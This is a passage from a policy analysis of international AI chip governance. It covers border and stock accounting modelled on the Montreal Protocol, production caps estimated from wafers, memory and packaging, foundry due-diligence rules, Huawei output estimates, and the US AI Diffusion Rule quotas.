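For AI chips, the same test would leave most importing countries with no recorded consumption, because chips usually reach their buyers inside servers, and a chip on a server board is part of the equipment that uses it. Suppose a country imports 90,000 loose chips, mounts them in servers and exports 85,000 of them in those servers. Under the treaty's rule, its consumption would be 90,000 and its customers' consumption would be zero. The assembling country would use up its quota, while the countries with the data centers could buy servers without limit.

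A chip agreement must therefore count every covered chip that crosses a border, whether it is loose, on a board or inside a machine. The declaration should list the model and number of chips in each server. One of Nvidia's rack-sized systems holds 72 GB300 processors, which together equal about 270 H100s by TPP, so a customs entry for "one server" gives very little information about how much computing power is being shipped.

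Trade rules have controlled equipment by its contents before. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1005/2009* (2009) covered trade in products and equipment that contain or rely on ozone-depleting substances. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)151* (2022) notes that these controls go beyond the treaty. In 1997 a group of African countries objected to imports of used refrigerators because these would keep them dependent on CFCs, and the treaty's members responded with non-binding recommendations. The problem has continued, since UNEP's index lists a later decision on illegal imports of refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment and another on trade in prohibited cooling equipment.

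Customs codes can create the same loophole by accident. UNEP's *Decision XIV/7* warns that importers sometimes avoided the limits because officials classified chemicals in storage containers by their function and so mistook them for products. The members agreed that whether the treaty applies depends on the contents, not the customs code. An AI chip likewise has to count whether it is listed as a processor, a graphics card or a data-processing machine.

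The border count also needs a lower cutoff. UNEP's *Decision IV/12* sets one for gases by excluding insignificant traces that manufacturing creates by accident. For chips, the cutoff should depend on the chip model rather than the quantity in a shipment, because an exporter could evade a quantity cutoff by sending many small parcels.

### One counting point

A chip may cross a border as a die, again as a finished package and again inside a server before it is installed. If each country counts whatever leaves its factories as production, the same chip enters the accounts several times.

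In an invented example, one country makes the dies for 50,000 chips, a second packages them, a third builds the servers and a fourth installs them. Each of the first three reports production of 50,000, so total reported production is 150,000. Consumption is also overcounted. The second country imports 50,000 dies, produces 50,000 packages and exports them all, so its calculated consumption is 50,000 even though it keeps none. The same happens to the third country. With the 50,000 that the fourth country actually received, world consumption comes to 150,000.

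Counting each chip at a single point prevents double counting. If a chip enters the accounts only when the finished package passes its final test, the second country reports production of 50,000 and exports of 50,000, and the third reports imports and exports of 50,000 each. Both have zero consumption, and the fourth country has consumption of 50,000. The first country has no entry in the chip accounts, although inspectors may still want to know how many dies it made.

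Final test is the best point to count a chip as produced, because the package is by then a working chip of a known model, with a TPP score that officials can look up. Counting earlier would mean counting wafers before their yield is known. If chips were counted only when someone built them into a server, far more companies would be involved and chips in storage would be missed. A package that fails the test never enters the accounts, so the production total needs no deduction for scrap. The plant should still have to show what happened to each failed package, because one that failed at full speed might work at a lower speed.

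After that, the chip keeps its single entry permanently. If an owner sends a faulty chip back to a maker in another country and gets a replacement, the two countries record one shipment in each direction, and only the replacement's original test counts as production.

The balance also needs a rule for goods that stop in a third country on the way to their destination. UNEP's *Decision IV/14* separates transit from re-export. If goods merely pass through the third country, the country of origin reports the export, the final destination reports the import, and the country in between reports nothing. If the intermediate country imports the goods and then re-exports them, that counts as two transactions, and it reports both. New Zealand treats goods as in transit if they leave within 20 working days.

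Under both methods, the intermediate country's consumption is zero if the goods arrive and leave in the same year. But records may not match if countries apply different methods to the same shipment. An H200 that travels from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then to China could appear in Taiwan's records as an export to the United States and in China's as an import from Taiwan, leaving both entries unmatched. The agreement should settle the method for each common route in advance. For chips, it would be safer to treat every stop as an import and a re-export, because goods can stay in transit long enough for someone to switch them on, as the H200s waiting in Hong Kong show.

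### A balance for five countries

This example uses invented figures, in thousands of H100-equivalents. Country A makes 100 and exports 90 to B. B ships 60 to C and 25 to D. D re-exports 10 to E. A, B, C and D are members of the agreement, and E is not.

| Country | Production | Imports | Exports | Consumption, all exports subtracted | Consumption under the non-member rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
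| A | 100 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 90 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 0 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Members' total | 100 | 175 | 185 | 90 | 100 |
| E (files no return) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | outside the accounts |

The members' imports add up to 175 units, although only 100 exist, because 85 of them entered both B and a second country. Gross imports therefore don't show how much computing power a group of countries has acquired, whereas net consumption avoids this double counting.

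The non-member rule changes only D's figure. Without the rule, D's consumption is the 15 units it kept. With the rule it is 25, so the 10 units that went to E still count against a member's limit. If D had a cap of 20, it would comply without the rule but exceed the cap by 5 with it, so the rule would give D's government a reason to stop the re-export or import less. The drawback is that D's figure then includes 10 units that are not in D.

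Now suppose that D's re-export goes unrecorded. D reports imports of 25 and exports of zero, so its consumption is 25 under either formula. The members' total is 10 + 5 + 60 + 25 = 100, which equals production. An auditor who compared the two totals would not detect the 10 units in E. Without the non-member rule, only the false accounts would balance, because the true ones would show consumption of 90 against production of 100.

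The totals match because of how the formula works. When the members add up their consumption, each shipment between two of them appears once as an import and once as an export, and cancels out. What remains is:

members' consumption = members' production + imports from non-members − exports to non-members that count as deductions

If the members import nothing from outside and can't deduct exports to non-members, their total consumption always equals their total production, wherever the chips have gone, so the equality can't confirm that the chips are where they are recorded as being.

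Comparing returns can reveal other errors. If B reported shipping 25 units to D and D reported receiving 20, the mismatch would show that something was wrong. This check requires exporters to name the destination and importers to name the source. UNEP's *Decision XXX/12* notes that a majority of the countries exporting controlled substances regularly report where their shipments go. In the example, however, B's and D's returns agree on the 25 units, and E files no return to compare with D's. Export records alone won't expose the missing 10 units, so someone has to go to D and count the units there.

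### The stock account

A physical count needs a figure to compare it with, and yearly consumption isn't enough, because the chips in D's data centers arrived over several years. The agreement needs a second account:

closing stock = opening stock + production + imports − exports − verified retirement

This account covers all the chips in a country, including those in warehouses. Each year's closing stock becomes the next year's opening stock. The Montreal Protocol caps only yearly flows, which suits chemicals that are being phased out but not chips that keep working for years.

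Officials should record exports to non-members on a separate line and subtract them from the stock account but not from the consumption account. D's 10 units count toward its consumption because D let them go to a non-member, but they are no longer in D. If the stock account still included them, inspectors would find a shortage every year even though D had reported honestly.

The next table gives D an invented opening stock of 40 and a verified retirement of 3, again in thousands of H100-equivalents.

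| D's stock account | Re-export recorded | Re-export unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 40 | 40 |
| Production | 0 | 0 |
| Imports | 25 | 25 |
| Exports | 10 | 0 |
| Verified retirement | 3 | 3 |
| Closing stock on paper | 52 | 62 |
| Stock that inspectors find | 52 | 52 |
| Difference | 0 | 10 |

The difference in the last row is the balance gap. Inspectors can tell from a gap of 10 that something is wrong, but not what. The chips may be in E, in an undeclared building in D, or on an unreported scrap heap.

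A false opening figure can hide the gap. Suppose D had declared an opening stock of 30 when it had 40. The records would show 30 + 25 − 3 = 52, and inspectors would find 52 despite the unrecorded re-export. D could have set aside the 10 undeclared units before the agreement began and used them to cover the export. The opening stock therefore needs its own thorough physical count, because no later shipping record will correct a mistake in it.

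Retirement needs proof for a similar reason. If D could write off 10 units as worn out without proof, it could sell them to E and still balance its books. The treaty's rule on approved destruction technologies is a useful model. Inspectors could watch an operator crush the chips, or collect the serial numbers and the remains. A broken chip should stay in the account until its destruction is verified, since someone may repair it.

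The credit for a destroyed chip should go only to the stock account. The treaty subtracts destroyed chemicals from production, which lets a country produce more. If a chip agreement did the same, an owner could hand over chips near the end of their lives and get permission for the same amount of TPP in new ones, which would last for years. That exchange may be acceptable under a cap on stock, because the total stays level, but under a production cap it would let factories exceed their limit for as long as there were old chips to destroy.

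Confiscated chips also need separate treatment. Under *Decision XIV/7*, illegal shipments that a country has proved and reported don't count toward its consumption if it keeps them off its own market. A chip agreement could adopt that rule to encourage seizures. The stock account should still include the confiscated chips, because the government now has them and they still work.

### Why production needs its own cap

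The treaty's negotiators argued over which total to limit. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols and proposed international controls on particular uses, while the European Community preferred to limit production capacity. According to the OECD, the negotiators agreed to cap both production and consumption because either cap alone could have given some regions a commercial advantage.

A cap on consumption alone does not directly limit production. If country A in the example had a consumption cap of 10 and no production cap, it could triple its output to 300, export 290, and still comply, because its consumption would remain 10. A chipmaker there could keep expanding as long as it had enough foreign customers.

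If every country had a cap, the customers' caps would stop this. The members' consumption adds up to their production, so capping all consumers would indirectly limit the producers. But an agreement is unlikely to cap every country. The non-member rule helps because A couldn't deduct direct sales to E, though A could still deduct sales to a member without a cap, or to a trader in another member country who then ships the chips to E without recording the export.

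The Montreal Protocol left such an opening for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as less harmful substitutes for CFCs. The treaty capped developed countries' consumption of HCFCs from 1996 but their production only from 2004. According to the OECD's 1997 summary, developing countries faced no HCFC limit until 2016. A factory in a developed country could therefore lawfully increase its output for eight years, as long as the extra gas went to developing countries that had joined the treaty.

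The members closed the gap. UNEP's *The Report of the Legal Drafting Group on Possible Adjustments and Amendment* (1999) contains a proposal to freeze each country's HCFC production at its 1997 level. The text now in force instead caps production at the average of a country's production and consumption baselines, plus an extra margin for supplying developing countries. This formula sets a net exporter's basic ceiling below its baseline production. Country A, which makes 100 and keeps 10, would get a basic ceiling of 55.

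A production cap also limits what a country could do if it left the agreement. A factory that makes 300 units for export can supply the home market the day after its government withdraws. For CFCs and several related chemicals, the members also addressed production capacity. UNEP's *Decision VII/9* provides that no country should install or commission new capacity after December 7, 1995.

A cap on production alone has a different weakness, since it doesn't determine who gets the chips. A could keep all 100 units or sell them all to C. Such a cap would not advance Washington's aim of keeping China behind, and importers would have little reason to join an agreement that let producers decide how many chips they got.

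## Counting and capping output at the factory

A production cap requires a trustworthy count of finished chips. Inspectors with access to the final test line can count the packages. If a government keeps them out, or they suspect that some packages bypass the declared line, they have to estimate output from what went into the factory.

### From wafers to chips

The basic estimate is:

chips = wafers × candidate dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package

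Candidate dies are the complete dies that fit on a wafer, and yield is the share of them that work. A hypothetical plant processes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 candidate dies on each wafer, a yield of 70 percent and two dies in each packaged chip. It prints 600,000 candidate dies a month, of which 420,000 work, enough for 210,000 chips.

An outsider can work out the number of candidates by buying one chip and measuring its die. A common approximation, for a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, is:

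candidates = π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For an 814-square-millimeter die, the size of the H100's, on a standard 300-millimeter wafer, the formula gives about 63 dies.

Yield is much harder to learn from outside, and small errors matter. The invented plant makes 195,000 chips a month at a yield of 65 percent and 225,000 at 75 percent, so an error of five points changes the estimate by 15,000 chips a month, or 180,000 a year. In the simplest model of chip defects, yield is e^(−defects per unit area × die area). In that model, about six more fatal defects on an entire wafer would lower the yield of an H100-sized die from 70 to 65 percent.

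Yield also depends on what the maker is willing to sell. The H100's die has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the main version with 132 of them switched on, so a die with a few bad blocks can still become an H100. A die with more bad blocks might be sold as a weaker product. Inspectors would therefore need a separate yield figure for each chip model.

Packaging causes further losses. If 5 percent of packages fail, only 199,500 of the plant's 210,000 chips remain. An advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so this plant always has about 30,000 unfinished wafers, enough for 630,000 chips. If an agreement took effect on January 1, the chips tested in the first quarter would come mostly from wafers started the year before.

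### Checking against memory and packaging

Inspectors can check the wafer estimate against two other inputs, the HBM stacks delivered to the packaging plant and the plant's packaging capacity. Suppose each chip needs eight stacks, and the plant can cut enough interposers for 15 chips from one silicon packaging wafer. The figures below are invented.

| Input in one month | Amount | Chips it could support |
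|---|---|---|
| Working logic dies | 420,000 | 210,000 |
| HBM stacks | 1,800,000 | 225,000 |
| Packaging wafers | 12,000 | 180,000 |

The scarcest input sets the limit, so the plant can finish at most 180,000 chips. An estimate from wafers alone would be 30,000 too high. The plant would have 60,000 dies and 360,000 memory stacks left over each month, which inspectors should be able to find in storage. If the parts aren't there, the plant may have sent them to an undeclared packager.

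Now suppose that packaging capacity is ample and the plant reports 210,000 chips, but it received enough memory for 225,000. The missing 120,000 stacks could be in storage, in failed packages or in 15,000 unreported chips. An error of five percentage points in the yield would also change the chip count by 15,000, so comparing wafers with memory would not settle the question. Inspectors would have to count the stored stacks and the scrap.

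These checks work best if the suppliers report separately. An operator trying to hide chips can understate the plant's memory purchases, but SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would also have to understate their sales.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers chip production. The Coalition Technical Body, made up of inspectors and technical staff, would coordinate monitoring of chip plants and their key inputs. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of logic dies and HBM and continue through testing, packaging and server assembly. Inspectors would then track each new chip until its owner installs it in a declared facility.

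Where tracking isn't feasible or hasn't been set up, AI chip production must stop until the technical body declares that acceptable measures are in place. This puts the burden on the producing country, because a government that refused inspectors would lose the right to make AI chips. The coalition would then never need to estimate that government's lawful output, but it would still have to find out whether production had stopped.

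Paragraph 7 allows but doesn't require the agreement's Executive Council to cap total annual production of AI chips, so that no country builds up enough spare capacity to race ahead after leaving the agreement. The cap should leave room to replace aging chips and expand modestly for approved uses. The draft doesn't set a number or divide the total among countries. The council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block a cap.

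Paragraph 7's stated aim is to prevent excess capacity, but it limits only output. A plant able to make 210,000 chips a month could comply with a limit of 100,000 and return to full output soon after its government withdrew. Capping capacity directly would be difficult, because the same production lines also make smartphone chips. The draft does place strict controls on chipmaking equipment, because a factory can supply chips for many years. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but equipment sales would need the council's unanimous approval.

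The draft refers to total production "of AI chips", which suggests a count of chips rather than of computing power. Such a cap would normally allow more computing power as chips improved. Another article in the draft partly prevents this by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips, but makers could still switch production to the most powerful existing design.

Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as a precedent. It allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Gate checks would be less useful at a chip plant, because a box of AI chips can look like a box of other processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think inspectors who examine the chips could identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and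 specialized circuits for matrix multiplication. An HBM test would miss designs such as the Rubin CPX that use other memory.

Most of the monitoring would take place in Taiwan, which most governments don't recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could open TSMC's plants to inspectors without requiring China to accept Taiwan as a member.

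### A global supply registry

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry in which every maker of high-performance AI chips would list its factories and report production volumes, technical specifications, sales and destinations. The registry would not restrict anything itself, but governments would use it to refuse export licenses to companies with suspicious records or to enforce a quota.

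Inspectors would carry out regular and surprise audits, comparing the registry entries with the factory's output logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large cloud companies. The purchase records are the most valuable check because the buyers keep them. A factory's logs and its registry entries could both contain the same false number.

Separately, the proposal would have countries or blocs divide production quotas among their manufacturers and coordinate the totals through an international agreement. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to the annual production quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, based on expected legitimate demand. Demand for AI chips would be harder to forecast, since companies buy them partly because their competitors do. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its production license or its access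 to design software and lithography tools.

Chipmakers would also record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, possibly a blockchain. This would stop a company from changing an entry later, but it wouldn't show that the entry was accurate. If a plant started 500 wafers and recorded 400, the ledger would preserve the wrong number. Someone would still have to count the wafers or compare the recorded number with the plant's purchases of blank wafers.

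The proposal also includes a register of critical manufacturing inputs, which lists lithography machines, advanced packaging equipment, specialty gases and photomasks. Photomasks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print a circuit, may be the most useful item for inspectors because each chip design needs its own set. A list of the masks in a plant therefore shows which chips it can print, though not how many it has printed.

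Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators could use MLPerf, a set of industry speed tests, to help decide which chips the registry covers. MLPerf results depend partly on software, and a company can decline to take part. TPP would be easier to apply because officials can calculate it from a chip's specifications before the chip goes on sale.

### What inspectors would see

To check a factory's output, inspectors would want to know how many wafers entered the line, how many dies passed the first electrical test, and how many packages passed the last one. Anyone with these numbers can calculate the plant's yield, which TSMC and its rivals guard because it reveals their costs and how well a new process is working. Production volumes by model would also show how many chips Nvidia or Google had ordered, months before either company announced its sales.

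There is more to protect inside the plant, where machine settings and the order of the process steps would help a competitor catch up. The draft agreement gives both the United States and China a role in verification, so a Chinese inspector could learn such details at TSMC, or an American inspector at SMIC, China's leading foundry. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal.

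Inspectors could count chips without knowing the machine settings. They could work where blank wafers enter, where dies leave for packaging, and at final test. They could record serial numbers and chip models, and keep rejected dies in sealed containers until they are destroyed. The inspecting body could keep each plant's figures confidential and publish only national totals in TPP. It would still know the yields, so companies would have to trust its staff. Because there are so few advanced plants, a national total might also reveal a single company's output.

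Design files are even more sensitive, and foundries don't always examine them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) notes that contracts may prohibit a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from the file. The Bureau prefers facts that a manufacturer can verify. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can work with the packager to establish how many transistors the finished package contains. Inspectors could use the same facts to identify chips that might fall under a cap, then test a few samples for speed.

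### Estimates of Chinese output

Nobody outside China can count the AI chips made there, and estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 differ fourfold. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The Financial Times had reported in February that Huawei planned to make 400,000, and the research firm SemiAnalysis later put the figure at around 800,000. Under a cap of 400,000 chips, Huawei would have used at most half its allowance by the lowest estimate and about double by the highest. All these figures date from 2025, and China's capacity has probably grown since.

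Part of the disagreement comes from counting chips rather than dies. Huawei's Ascend 910B has one main logic die, and its successor, the 910C, has two. The 400,000 chips in the Financial Times report were 300,000 910Bs and 100,000 910Cs, which together need 500,000 dies. Kessler's 200,000 chips would need 400,000 dies if they were all 910Cs. The Financial Times figure is twice Kessler's in chips but could be only 25 percent higher in dies.

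Yield adds more uncertainty. The Financial Times reported that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen from about 20 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year, which would roughly double output from the same number of wafers. Analysts also have to guess how SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, divides its advanced wafers between AI chips and phone processors.

The biggest difficulty is that a chip finished in 2025 may contain parts made in earlier years. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. The die figure included dies Huawei already had in storage. An analyst who counts only the dies SMIC can make will therefore get a lower number than one who counts the chips Huawei can finish and sell. Both counts may be correct, but only the second matches a cap that counts chips at final test. An estimate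 for Huawei alone also leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Hygon.

### Stored dies and the TSMC–Huawei case

Many of the stored dies came from Taiwan. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. American rules had prohibited TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020. The design matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on a trade blacklist in January 2025.

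Estimates of the number of dies also vary. Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million, and Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at close to three million. Those totals would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million 910Cs. Allen's sources said that about three-quarters of 910Cs survived packaging, which would reduce the range to 750,000 to 1.1 million.

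Each 910C also needs eight HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese buyers had collected about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. If these figures are roughly right, Huawei had enough memory for all the dies from TSMC and could have kept finishing chips for a year or more even if every Chinese foundry had stopped work.

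A production cap applied at final test would count these chips in the year Huawei packaged them. The parts still in storage are the danger, because a country could join an agreement, obey its cap for several years while collecting dies and memory, and then withdraw and package them all. Packaging takes weeks, whereas starting from blank wafers takes months. An agreement should therefore require every member to declare its unpackaged dies, HBM stacks and unfinished wafers when it joins, and it should limit how many a member may hold. Three months' supply would probably cover normal production.

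The case also shows a limit of counting at the foundry. TSMC presumably had accurate records of every die it made for Sophgo, so an inspector could have confirmed the total without noticing that the information about the customer was false.

### Making foundries answer for their customers

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025, tries to deal with false customers. Before then, foundries relied largely on what designers told them about a chip's performance, along with official warning signs, such as a chip having HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The bureau concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the controlled level of performance. A customer could order dies with just under 50 billion transistors from a foundry, then have another company package two of them together with memory. Neither the foundry's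 records nor the die would show what the finished chip could do.

The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. The Bureau now presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes on a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled data-center chip. The foundry or packager needs a license to export the chip unless it qualifies for an exception or overcomes the presumption. It can overcome the presumption by showing that the chip's designer is reliable or that the finished package has few enough transistors, in most cases fewer than 30 billion. The transistor count must be confirmed by an approved packager, or by the foundry if it packaged the chip itself.

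The Bureau began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, and Apple, and 24 approved packagers. An unlisted designer could count as "authorized" if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and gave the foundry information about itself and its chips. From April 2026, authorized status required an application for full approval and expired after 180 days.

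Foundries must report to the Bureau every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorized designers, including the designer, the product and the quantity sold. These reports resemble part of a production registry, but they leave out the largest producers, including Nvidia and AMD, because foundries don't have to file them for approved designers. To use the reports for a production cap, the Bureau would have to extend them to approved designers too.

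In November 2026 the Bureau tightened the rule. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries and packagers can no longer overcome the presumption by confirming the transistor count if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country already subject to the chip controls, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorized, even if its chip is small. The change makes sense if the main worry is front companies, because a correct transistor count doesn't show who will receive the chip. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the aim is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in third countries.

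The 2026 license requirement for data-center chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized covers shipments to every destination, so it also affects some friendly countries. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

The new rule also quickly disrupted production of ordinary chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that TSMC held back shipments to Chinese and other designers, including processors for phones and cars, while it checked whether they complied. The presumption about 16- and 14-nanometer chips dates from 2025, though the article describes it as new. The 2026 change narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. 이's *美,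 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports concern in South Korea that losing the quick route through approved packagers would hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

The rule would probably have made the Sophgo order harder to place. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorized designer. Under the 2025 version, TSMC would have needed a license unless the finished package stayed below the transistor limit, and Chinese designers have been unable to use that exemption since November 2026. A front company in an allied country might still be able to place such an order, at least until the Bureau examined its application. The rule also depends on American jurisdiction over chips made with American technology, and it doesn't show the US government what SMIC makes for Huawei in China.

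### Would a cap lead to more factories?

Critics can argue that a production cap would encourage countries to build their own factories. If TSMC could sell only a fixed number of chips, prices would rise, and governments whose countries were last to be supplied would have good reason to pay for domestic production. Production would then shift from a few well-known plants toward sites that inspectors don't know about. Controls on customers could have a similar effect, since a chip designer that TSMC turns away may have its next chip made at a Chinese foundry.

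Defenders reply that building an advanced chip industry takes more than money. ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, and no other company makes them. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with older machines that need more steps, which raises costs and probably lowers yields. HBM is also scarce. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Changxin Memory Technologies might produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 910Cs. Scher and colleagues conclude that the supply chain would be hard to copy in secret, though they acknowledge that China already makes some notable AI chips.

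The defenders have the better case for the next few years, provided that the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and the United States all keep restricting equipment and memory, but their case is much weaker over a decade. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that the bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments wait to make an agreement. China also began building its own industry long before anyone proposed a cap, so a cap might not change its plans much. It could affect countries such as India or the Gulf states more, because they can buy foreign chips today and would have more reason to build factories if their supply became uncertain.

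The strength of that incentive depends on how many chips a country can still import. A government with a dependable quota would have little reason to spend tens of billions of dollars on a factory that might take a decade to become competitive. Monitors could also watch the output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for early warning of a rise in domestic chip production. If Chinese companies made ten million HBM stacks a year, they would have enough for 1.25 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and memory supply would no longer limit Huawei to a few hundred thousand.

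## Quotas for importing countries

The United States has written two import quotas for AI chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set the same fixed limit on computing power for most countries. A rule of January 2026 ties exports to China to the quantity that American customers have bought. The US government tracks both quotas and counts only chips that American export rules cover, so chips that Huawei makes and sells in China don't count toward either.

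### The fixed quota of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 listed partners, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and ten members of the European Union, could import AI chips for use there without a numerical limit. The Bureau would normally refuse a license for China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries. Every other country got a quota of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 through 2027.

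The Bureau would presume that it should approve an application until the country reached its quota, and would refuse applications after that. It could raise the quota by up to 100 percent for a country whose government gave assurances that it would protect the chips. It had not listed any country for a higher quota when it published the rule.

### When a chip counted, and against whom

The Bureau would have counted chips against a country's quota when it approved the export license, before the chips shipped. To stop companies from reserving quota they didn't need, it required a purchase order with each application and normally gave the exporter one year to ship. The paragraph on counting quota use does not provide for returning quota if a license lapsed. An order for 10,000 H100s that was canceled after approval could therefore have used up a fifth of a country's quota.

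The regulation adds up licenses "cumulatively beginning in 2025", so the 790 million quota didn't renew each year, and chips that a country had imported before 2025 didn't count. One passage in the rule's preamble is inconsistent with this, because it refers to chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which could suggest a new 790 million each January.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips licensed to a company without special approval would count against the quota of the country where they were going, whoever owned them. For example, if an American cloud company without that approval had wanted to build a data center in Poland, which was in the quota group, its chips would have counted against Poland's quota. But another provision gave companies headquartered in the listed countries a presumption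 of approval and didn't mention the quota. If that presumption applied even after the quota ran out, the American company could have used up Poland's allowance and kept receiving licenses after Polish companies no longer could.

The document is inconsistent about whether re-exporting chips restored a country's quota. According to the preamble, chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". The regulation calls the quota a "permitted cumulative installed base", which also implies that re-exported chips should be subtracted. But its method of calculation adds up licenses without subtracting anything.

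Suppose a country in the quota group imported 10,000 H100s, totaling 158 million TPP, and later sent them to another such country. With the preamble's credit, the first country's total would fall back to zero and the second country's would rise to 158 million. Under the regulation's method, the full 158 million would count toward both countries' totals. Even a sale within one country could have counted twice, since the new owner would usually have needed its own license.

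The preamble's credit had a different flaw, because chips that went missing stopped counting against the quota. A country could have lost 10,000 chips to smugglers and then imported 10,000 more. It is safer to return quota only after the next country confirms that the chips arrived or someone verifies that they no longer work. The Bureau never ran the accounts, so it never had to choose a method.

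### Chips outside the country quota

The 790 million TPP quota limited only part of what a country could import. The Bureau planned to approve some data center operators in advance, and their chips didn't count toward the quota.

An operator approved as a National Validated End User had a separate ceiling in each country where it held that approval. To qualify, it had to own its chips, meet security requirements and disclose its ties to governments and armed forces in arms-embargoed countries. The ceiling covered all the computing power the operator had installed there under the rule and rose on a fixed schedule.

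| Period | Ceiling per operator per country, millions of TPP | H100s | Multiple of the country quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 0.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 3.4 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 5.4 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 6.4 |

The Bureau aimed to keep each approved operator about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The ceilings work out to round numbers of H100s, so officials probably started from clusters of those chips and converted them into TPP. The ceilings rise eightfold between early 2025 and early 2027, doubling every eight months, while the ordinary country quota stays flat.

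The rule didn't limit the number of approved operators in a country. With three of them, a country could have had about 16 billion TPP in 2027, equivalent to roughly a million H100s, and only 5 percent of that would have come from the country quota. A government that wanted more computing power therefore had good reason to help its companies win approval, and the Bureau intended the quota to have that effect.

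Operators headquartered in a listed country could instead seek global approval as Universal Validated End Users. Their limits were shares of their own computing power, including that of their parents and subsidiaries. They could place at most 25 percent outside the listed countries, and at most 7 percent in any one unlisted country. American operators also had to keep at least half in the United States.

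A hypothetical American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 500,000 abroad. Of those, up to 250,000 could have gone outside the listed countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. To use the whole 250,000, the company would have needed sites in at least four such countries. If its total computing power had doubled, each limit would have doubled too.

The rule also exempted small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. Since the Bureau added up only licensed chips, these orders would not have touched the quota. Thirty buyers taking the full amount in one year would have received:

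30 × 26.9 million = 807 million TPP

That is more than the country's three-year allocation. Ten buyers could have reached the same total by using the exemption in all three years.

Several conditions made the exemption harder to abuse. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't multiply it by setting up subsidiaries. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and send the Bureau the buyer's certificate within 30 days. But unrelated companies could each claim the full amount. The Bureau replied that such quantities are well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. That answer is reasonable if the danger is one large cluster and the buyers don't link their chips, but it's weak if the quota is supposed to limit a country's total.

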